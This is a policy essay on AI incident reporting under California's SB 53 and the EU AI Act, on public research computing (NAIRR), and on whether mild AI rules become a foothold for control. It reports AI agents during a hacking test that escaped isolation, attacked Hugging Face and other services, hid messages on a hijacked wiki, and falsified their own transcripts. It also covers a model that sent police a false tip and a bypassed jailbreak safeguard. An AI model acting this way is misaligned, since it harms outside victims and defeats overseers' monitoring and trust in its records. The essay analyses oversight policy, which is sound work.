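Whoever receives the reports must be able to use them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. California's Office of Emergency Services is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, so its technical competence is in doubt. But the office has begun to acquire some. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), now works there.

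### What aviation learned about near misses

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection matters because often only the people who made a mistake know about it.

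AI has no equivalent yet. The AI Incident Database covers harms that have already happened but, as Kolt and colleagues point out, not near misses. SB 53's whistleblower protection does little to fill this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can report a company's violations directly to the authorities. But an employee who sees a near miss that the law doesn't cover has no violation to report. According to a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, two OpenAI employees warned executives about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and the executives ignored them.

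Aviation also has independent accident investigators, who cover test flights as well as ordinary ones, as cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* observes. An AI equivalent would have been useful in July, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

### The Hugging Face attack by its dates

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It intended to keep the models on isolated computers, but they got out and looked for the test answers on other companies' systems.

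The first signs came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an AI agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. Those leaders allowed the tests to resume.

The main intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and on 16 July published a notice, *Security incident disclosure*, saying that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police but still didn't know whose model was responsible.

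OpenAI did not initially know that its own models were involved in the attack either. It began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and made the connection the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July. A week later, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to study the models' behaviour, published theirs the same day. OpenAI found that software it already used to read models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. The current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

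Even then the account was incomplete. On 25 September, outside researchers published a reconstruction of the agents' actions. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. OpenAI replied that the findings matched activity it was already investigating.

The public therefore learned about the attack in stages over ten weeks, almost entirely because two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI went public within two days of its security alert. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* focuses on the delay before 21 July, but the longer delay was inside OpenAI, between late May and 19 July. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident doesn't apply to a developer that hasn't noticed one.

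### Why California's law arguably required no report

Three of the four categories clearly don't apply, since there were no reported deaths or injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception, has several conditions, and in July Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about whether each was met.

The first condition is that the models deceived their developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI has since noted that some of them falsified their own transcripts, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

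The second is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because the exemption is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking in a controlled setting.

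The hardest condition to meet is that the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that injured nobody is much less severe than one that kills 50 people. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI could reply that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible harm a little, and that the law can't be meant to cover every such improvement.

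The law also covers only incidents involving models above its computing threshold, and LawAI found no public data confirming that the internal model mainly responsible exceeded it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also took part, but a future attack might involve only smaller models.

OpenAI may still have informed California. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But the law requires a developer to judge how dangerous an event was before it knows whether to report it, even though reports are meant to help officials make that judgement.

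The legislature's stated purpose may explain the gap. Its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's impacts after deployment, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### Why the EU received a report

Read literally, the EU's AI Act would not have covered the attack either, because Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. But the European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered, and so does the code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The guidelines' examples are cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The second example implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

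The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, which made them hard to apply to an internal model. LawAI argues that the rules still covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. A developer must report an incident even if its model contributed only indirectly, and a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information.

The guidelines and the code aren't binding, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report. It may have reported because it thought it had to, or because the attack was already front-page news. LawAI calls the result lucky, and OpenAI's other incidents suggest that's fair.

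### Cases that went unreported or came late

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law was at least part of the reason. The rule on cybersecurity breaches seems to cover attempts to steal credentials, unless they aren't "serious", a word that nobody has defined precisely.

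If OpenAI had reported the RubyGems incident within the code's five-day deadline, officials would have known, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI's agents were attacking outsiders. Officials might have done nothing, but they would have had a reason to ask about OpenAI's other tests.

Two more OpenAI cases are less clear. In June its models breached an Australian government health portal, and the company hasn't said whether it told the AI Office. It did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. Without a date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported "without undue delay". The AI Office could publish the date of each report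 without revealing anything sensitive.

Anthropic had similar trouble after its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic disclosed the case that month along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

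The Philadelphia tip fits none of California's four categories, and it wasn't the kind of cybersecurity breach the EU's guidelines describe. It was a near miss in the aviation sense, because a more believable tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. A weaker spam filter might not catch the model's next false message.

The police and Hugging Face both had to wait for a developer to tell them whose model had entered their systems. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A similar requirement that AI developers promptly notify victims would cost little, and its benefit doesn't depend on any view about catastrophe. LawAI's list of proposed amendments doesn't include such a requirement.

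### Proposed repairs and what they cost

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. LawAI responded by proposing seven amendments, ranked by priority. Neither document estimates the costs in dollars, so the table lists the kind of cost to expect instead.

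| LawAI's proposed amendment | Main cost | A capability skeptic's reason to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Report stolen weights, evasion of controls, autonomous cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt | More reports, and better monitoring to detect incidents | Strong: these are ordinary security failures |
| Let the Office of Emergency Services add categories | Less certainty for companies, more discretion for officials | Weak |
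| Cover all of a frontier developer's models, whatever their size | Reports about minor models | Fairly strong: victims don't care about a model's size |
| Report near misses and anything else the developer considers important | Many more reports, and legal risk for the developer | Moderate, if honest reporters are safe from penalties |
| Let the state investigate, and make developers keep evidence for five years | Lawyers, outside experts and staff time | Strong: investigations can disprove alarming claims |
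| Replace summaries of internal risk assessments with quarterly reports on catastrophic risks | Continuous staff work | Weak: the benefit is the one in dispute |
| Share reports with other governments and warn exposed developers | Leaks of trade secrets or security flaws | Strong: others can fix the same flaw |

The first amendment would do the most good because it lists events that a company can observe, such as a model attacking somebody else's computer. The executive order's phrase "loss of control" is harder to apply, and Arnold and Llerena warn against basing a definition on such contested terms. If a law copied the order's wording, developers and officials could end up arguing about whether a model that disobeyed for an hour was ever out of control.

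The number of reports should be manageable. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, and an office could read that many reports properly. Near misses could be far more numerous, since models try to cheat on tests all the time. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports.

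A more serious drawback is that reporting duties can reward companies for not looking for incidents, because a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would cost more than writing the reports, because developers would have to run monitoring software on internal tests, but OpenAI decided to do that anyway after July.

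Protecting companies that report would also help. LawAI suggests that the EU could treat a developer that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith. Full immunity, as in aviation, would be harder to defend, because a company whose agents have stolen another firm's data is in a different position from a pilot who reports an honest mistake. The victim should still be able to sue.

Capability skeptics have a particular reason to want incidents investigated. After the Hugging Face attack, some security researchers doubted that it showed how capable the models were. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a failure of control, because models that could carry out such an attack were not fully contained. Researcher Stephen Casper asked how hard the test environment had been to escape and how much the instructions had pressured the models. Readers can't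 answer either question from a report that gives only a date and a short description.

OpenAI's technical report contained evidence for both sides. The models had found several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which supports the people who were alarmed. But OpenAI also found that, in a similar test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. And many of the agents kept attacking when they already had the answer they needed, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. Skeptics can use the last two findings to argue that the danger came mostly from a badly run experiment, and they would have neither if OpenAI had kept quiet.

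It is less settled who should investigate, since METR and Redwood Research took part only at OpenAI's invitation. *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, so existing law has some force. But LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or even a second report.

Opponents of regulation may accept less than capability skeptics do. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, approves of SB 53's reporting rules because they produce information that lawmakers need. But it endorses the law partly for being narrow, and several of LawAI's amendments would widen it. The version most likely to keep that support would add a short list of observable events and leave out the power to create new categories.

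### What California has adopted so far

None of the amendments is law. The state's recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after Newsom's deadline, and include expanding incident reporting. But the same recommendation would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Others would set mandatory safety standards and let the state cap the use of AI in designing its own successors. Someone who wants better incident reports may oppose those other measures, so a separate bill on reporting would better test what skeptics accept.

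Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI. He leaves office in early January, so any bill not ready by then will need his successor's signature. The EU could move faster, because the AI Office can clarify its guidelines without new legislation.

For now, most of the changes are voluntary, so companies can reverse them. OpenAI has published a framework for sharing information about incidents and has called for common global standards. It also expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

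New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January with the same four categories, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would raise the same doubts there as in California. California's Office of Emergency Services is also due to begin its annual summaries of critical safety incidents that month. If the attack didn't meet the definition, the first summary could omit it, even though it was the best-known AI incident of 2026.

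## How to fund public AI research that both sides want

Incident reports can show that an AI system did harm, but it takes research to learn how often this happens, why, and what would prevent it. Most researchers outside the large AI companies lack the computing power to study advanced models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), lends them computing power. Both parties in Congress support it, but its yearly funding is about a fourteenth of what its designers recommended.

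### What the NAIRR provides

The NAIRR connects researchers with computing time, datasets, AI models and software from federal agencies, universities and companies. It doesn't have one big supercomputer of its own. NSF says the pilot version, which began in January 2024, has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners. Teachers can also request resources for their classes.

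Getting computing time takes four steps:

1. A researcher based in the United States picks one of the resources on offer and estimates how much of it the project needs. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit.
2. The researcher sends in a proposal of less than three pages, at any time of year.
3. Other researchers review the proposals about once a month, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot. Someone who applies by the 15th typically gets an answer by the end of the following month.
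4. A successful project can use the resource for 12 months.

A researcher who just misses the 15th could wait about ten weeks for an answer. That is quick for a government programme but slow for studying a dangerous new model. A faster route for urgent requests would help and would cost little, because the reviewers already meet monthly.

### From task force to operations center

| Date | Step | Vote or sum |
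|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law and sets up a task force | |
| January 2023 | The task force recommends a full NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years |
| January 2024 | NSF starts the pilot | |
| September 2024 | House science committee approves the first CREATE AI Act | |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan backs the NAIRR | |
| Fiscal 2026 | Congress funds the NAIRR | $30 million |
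| June 2026 | House science committee approves the second CREATE AI Act | 29 to 0 |
| September 2026 | NSF announces an operations center | $35 million over five years |

The pilot began under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The NAIRR survived, and Trump's own plan called for a lean, lasting organisation to run it. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026. NSF asked for bids in September 2025 and a year later chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with its counterpart in Texas.

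The new center's $35 million pays for services that help people use the computers, such as a national website, training and user support. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) describes the center's task as turning a successful pilot into a long-term national capability.

The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. The House science committee first approved it in 2024 along with eight other AI bills (Axios, 2024), but Congress did not pass it before the term ended. The current House version has 26 Democratic sponsors and 9 Republican ones, including Jay Obernolte, who introduced it. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no vote by the full House as of early September. Sponsorship of the Senate version is more evenly split between the parties. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April 2026, and AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists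 two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors.

Like the bill on CAISI, both versions lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Congress could also write the NAIRR into law through Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

### Why both parties like it

One reason to fund public AI research is competition with China. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), linked to the technology company Cognizant, counts more than 300 AI bills in this Congress and calls the CREATE AI Act a rare bipartisan chance to help America "win the AI race".

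Another is geography, because Congress wants more research money to reach states that usually win little of it. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) quotes a target of 17% of NSF's research funding for these states, as far as practicable. Two of the four senators who introduced the CREATE AI Act represent South Dakota and New Mexico, both of which qualify. A university there is unlikely to buy thousands of advanced chips, but its researchers can apply to the NAIRR.

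The third reason is access for people who don't work at a large AI company. This appeals to Democrats who worry about corporate power and to Republicans who want more start-ups. The industry doesn't seem to feel threatened, since the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, as an endorser.

None of these reasons requires anyone to believe that AI is dangerous. Research on safety, reliability, security and privacy was one of five subject areas in the pilot's 2024 call for proposals, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The other four were health, infrastructure such as farms and power grids, manufacturing, and the environment. A capability skeptic can want the NAIRR for its cancer research alone, so the NAIRR does well under the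 IPCC's rule of not counting the disputed benefit.

For the same reason, a vote for the NAIRR is weak evidence of support for research on AI risks. Senator Todd Young's office did say the bill would also focus on "improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI" (*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). But a legislator could support the programme for its other benefits and be content if it funded no safety research.

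### How much of the support became money

For fiscal 2026, the House appropriations committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $30 million, and the final law provided that amount, according to a University of Colorado summary. These proposals are better evidence of support for the pilot than the final votes on the whole law, because each committee had to choose a figure for this programme.

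The task force's estimate is about $430 million a year, so Congress is paying for roughly 7% of the full resource. Company donations make up some of the difference. In its plan for fiscal 2027, the administration promises to move the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but the AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives no separate sum for it.

The same request would cut NSF's AI funding by about a third, from $965 million in its 2025 plan to $655 million. NSF's total budget would fall by more than half, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. NSF expects that it could then fund only 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. These figures appear in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The briefing also cites 2021 testimony by NSF's director that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that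 deserved support, even though its budget was far larger than the one now proposed.

Such cuts would undermine the NAIRR even if its own budget survived, because a university that loses its NSF grant may have nobody left to use the free supercomputer time. Many of the graduate students who design the experiments and read the results depend on NSF grants for their pay. NSF made 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers.

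Congress has so far refused the deepest cuts. The administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026 too, and Congress provided more than twice that. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the committee approved a bill with $7 billion for NSF for 2027, a 20% cut. The bill covered several departments, and the vote was 32 to 28.

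Other AI programs are getting much larger sums. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional centers that will share computing power and data. In July, the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in federally backed science, as Kovac reported. Most of this money is for using AI to make discoveries rather than finding out how AI fails, so the totals for "AI" don't show how much the government spends on AI risks.

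Public funding also comes with more political control than it used to. In April 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board that governs NSF, and their seats were still empty in early July. An August 2025 executive order requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants. One appointee could reject a study of AI accidents as alarmist, and a later one could reject a study likely to show that the risks are exaggerated. Both camps would be better protected if scientists chose the projects, as they do when the NAIRR allocates computing time.

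### Who benefits from shared computing

In 2021, two research institutes in New York, AI Now and Data & Society, argued that a national research resource could entrench the large cloud companies. If the government rented computing power from them, public money would go to the firms whose dominance the programme was supposed to offset, and researchers would come to depend on their tools.

The pilot gives this argument some support. NSF paid the San Diego center to provide technical help to researchers using NVIDIA's cloud platform, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. Some companies also collaborate on selected projects. But NSF also pays for public machines. Its 2027 request includes $81.5 million, nearly three times what Congress gave the NAIRR in 2026, to continue building a supercomputing facility in Texas. The facility's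 director expects NAIRR users to rely on it.

The dependence matters most when a researcher wants to test a product of the company donating the computing time. Even if the company never interferes, the researcher may worry about how the findings will affect their next application. NSF could avoid this by reserving time on publicly owned machines for projects that evaluate its partners' models.

California has tried to address the ownership problem directly. SB 53, its transparency law, provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the vetoed SB 1047 also included. A consortium is to design the cluster, including a cloud platform that CalCompute would own and host itself, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. Ownership would give researchers more independence, but the state would have to keep replacing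 chips that soon go out of date.

Another objection is that shared computing speeds up AI capabilities as well as safety research. That is true to some extent, since a researcher who learns to train models more efficiently helps everyone who trains them. But the funding is small by the industry's standards. The NAIRR's annual appropriation, which hundreds of projects share, is less than a third of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training a single model. Even with companies' donations, the program is unlikely to speed up the leading developers much.

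A full NAIRR at $430 million a year would deserve closer scrutiny. So does a separate project in which the Allen Institute for AI is developing fully open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA. People who worry about dangerous models have more reason to examine this project than the NAIRR, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The project's supporters can answer that the developers can check biology and materials science models for dangerous knowledge before releasing them.

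NSF could settle part of this argument by publishing what share of the NAIRR's resources goes to safety, security and evaluation. Neither its announcement of the operations center nor Bruch's gives a share. Bruch lists "interpretability, security and trust" as one of the programme's four goals, and NSF's announcement doesn't mention safety. The figures would be most useful if they covered computing time as well as projects, because one large training run can use more computing time than a hundred small studies of its risks.

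### The dispute over what to study

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI safety research focuses too much on what models can do and neglects what happens when people use them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy" and ask for more money to study questions such as how attackers use AI.

AI 2027 calls the claim about safety research false, unless the term is defined so narrowly that the claim is true by definition. It says that at major AI conferences, papers on ordinary concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It therefore describes the proposed compromise as giving still more to the side that already has most of the resources.

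The AI Futures Project gives no count to support this ratio. It gives numbers for a related claim, that Microsoft alone has more researchers working on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies together have on alignment. Microsoft reported over 400 people in its "responsible AI" division in 2024. For alignment, the group took a late-2022 projection of 500 researchers worldwide by 2025 and assumed that a quarter worked at companies, which gives 125 researchers.

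That comparison is rough at best. Some of Microsoft's 400 may enforce company policy rather than do research, and the 125 is a projection from before the AI boom. The headcounts are also too old to describe 2026, because far more people and money have since gone into AI. In the same reply, the group says it dislikes counting papers because the number is too easy to game.

Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because research on ordinary harms can be plentiful and still neglect what happens in practice. A paper that measures bias on a standard set of questions counts as research on ordinary harm, but it doesn't show whether a bank's AI system turned down the wrong customers last year or how fraudsters use chatbots.

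The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police mainly because companies chose to disclose them, which fits the complaint that too few researchers study AI in use. In both cases, a model also did something its developer hadn't intended, which is the kind of failure the AI 2027 authors want more people to study.

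Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning also supports some of that work. They say research could settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk. If so, it is worth funding, because a convincing answer either way would end the dispute. They also want better alternatives to training methods that lead AI to satisfy the letter of its goal but not the intent. Their example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

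The disagreement over money is therefore mostly about the size of the budget. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for an increase, which needn't take money from alignment researchers while budgets are growing. If NSF's AI funding falls by a third, every new study of fraud will compete with a study of misalignment for funding. People on both sides who want their work funded share an interest in preventing that cut.

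Official plans currently include something for each side. NSF's request lists interpretability, control and robustness among the subjects it will support. The House committee's report for 2027 encourages NSF to fund research on AI's implications for society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Neither document specifies an amount for those subjects.

### Projects both sides could support

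Narayanan and Kapoor suggest adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Before it starts, they agree on the method and write down the result each expects. Neither can then easily dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming the design.

Deception would be a good subject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an important but ordinary engineering problem, and they expect advances in AI to improve both deception and its detection. AI 2027 predicts that methods of controlling AI will stop working once it becomes much more capable. A joint team could train a series of increasingly capable models to hide something, then measure how often the best available detectors catch them. If detection kept up across the series, there would be some reason to worry less about the loss of control that AI 2027 predicts. If it fell steadily behind, Narayanan and Kapoor would have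 to explain why the trend would stop.

The study couldn't show what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has one to test. It would also need a lot of computing power and access to strong models, which the NAIRR exists to provide.

Public funding could also support studies of real misuse. Researchers could take a random sample of fraud cases from banks or the police, rather than relying on news reports as the AI Incident Database does. They could then check how many cases involved AI, what the AI contributed and whether the criminal could easily have managed without it. Repeating the study every year would show whether new models were changing anything. A capability skeptic might expect little change, but a bank would find the results useful either way.

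AI 2027 might treat fraud as a distraction. But the researchers studying fraud could also use company logs and victims' reports to examine cases in which an AI agent acted against its instructions. Companies would have to share those logs, and the researchers would need a legal safe harbour for handling them. Both camps already support safe harbours.

NSF can move quickly without a new law. The 2021 defence act that contained the National AI Initiative Act also set up a pilot programme of grants for fast-moving, high-priority topics, with short project descriptions and internal review. NSF could use that model to send researchers to study an incident while the logs still exist, and should require them to publish their results publicly. But in its report, the House committee tells NSF to stop carrying out the previous administration's policies on public access to research.

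## The objection that harmless measures become a foothold for control

According to the foothold objection, harmless-looking measures create the offices, data and precedents from which stricter control of AI companies will follow. Testing the companies' models, collecting their incident reports and defining which of them count as frontier developers might give a government such a hold, but lending computing time to researchers gives it hardly any. David Sacks made the foothold argument to President Trump in May 2026 and persuaded him to postpone the order on voluntary testing. A month later, the government was deciding when two of the leading companies could sell their newest models.

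### The objection at full strength

A testing office that can't block a model still gives a government much of what it needs to block one: staff who can judge the model, a definition of what is dangerous, regular contact with developers and advance notice of their releases. A president frightened by a new model then only has to issue an order. Opponents can see a licensing bill and fight it, but a voluntary arrangement that gradually becomes a condition of doing business is hard to fight. Officials also have an incentive to block too much, because the public will blame them if they allow a model that causes a disaster but can't see the useful products that never came out.

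Some people who favour government testing accept part of this objection. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein supported the order that Trump postponed, but they concede in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one.

Tillipman (2026) gives two precedents in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. FedRAMP began as White House budget office guidance on approving cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling them to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. Industry lobbying narrowed those rules and delayed them for years, but didn't stop them.

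If the objection is right, few of these measures are no-regret. In the worked example with invented numbers, building capacity beat doing nothing by 1 if AI stayed ordinary, and restricting development had a payoff of −400. Suppose that a government with this capacity will needlessly restrict AI with probability q. The average payoff of capacity in the ordinary future is then:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−400) = 1 − 401q

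This is negative if q is above 1 in 401, or about 0.25%, so even a slight foothold effect would cancel the side benefits. But a government that builds nothing might also restrict AI in a panic. If it does so with probability r, the average payoff of doing nothing is −400r, and capacity is still the better choice whenever:

1 − 401q > −400r

If r is 10%, for instance, capacity is better as long as q is below about 10.2%. The case for capacity therefore depends on whether it makes needless restriction more or less likely.

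### Five ways a mild measure could lead to a strict one

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An office seeks more work | Its leaders ask for new powers | It stays advisory for years, or loses tasks |
| Collected data invites use | Officials use confidential test results to restrict a developer | Restrictions rest on information from elsewhere |
| Voluntary practice becomes expected | Companies that decline lose contracts or face retaliation | A leading developer declines and nothing happens |
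| Stricter laws reuse definitions | New duties apply to terms taken from a milder law | Strict rules use their own terms, or came first |
| Large firms gain from rules that burden rivals | Small firms face costs or delays that large ones escape | The costs fall mainly on the largest firms |

A strict measure that follows a mild one doesn't prove that the mild one caused it, because a new danger could have prompted both. Stronger evidence would be that officials relied on the mild measure's staff, data or definitions when they imposed the strict one.

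### From voluntary testing to approved releases

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing agreements |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only |
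| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has approval for a broad launch |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the framework for voluntary access but don't publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety practices |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

*Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a much stronger measure on television. Alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, he wanted companies to release such models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". This would amount to a licence, because the Food and Drug Administration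 (FDA) approves medicines before anyone may sell them.

The order of 2 June did not go nearly that far. Besides the 30 days of early access, it let developers ask whether a model was dangerous enough to be "covered" and help choose the trusted partners who would get it next. The disclaimer that Sacks praised is in the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), but it applies only to the section on testing. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and another rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

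A Just Security article argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system unless Congress or an existing statute authorized it. If so, the administration gave up very little by including the disclaimer. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as mostly extending existing testing agreements to more agencies and expresses doubt that it would change what companies did.

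Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by citizenship, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards. Recorded Future's *The Shift* relays Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak let Fable do nothing meaningfully more dangerous than weaker models could already do. Anthropic blocked it anyway, although this meant refusing some harmless requests, and restored access on 1 July. An unnamed senior official gave the administration's version in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest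 AI models*, blaming the company's unwillingness to address the problem and saying it had damaged trust.

OpenAI's case went more smoothly. The company had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At their request, it first released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it gave them. The company objected mildly, saying it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI got approval for a broad launch 12 days later.

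The framework for voluntary access might have replaced these improvised decisions with rules, but the administration kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers complained about this. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to UK AISI, which tests American models before their release.

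The September accord is much more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each company will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. But the White House was already considering whether to make the accord binding when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

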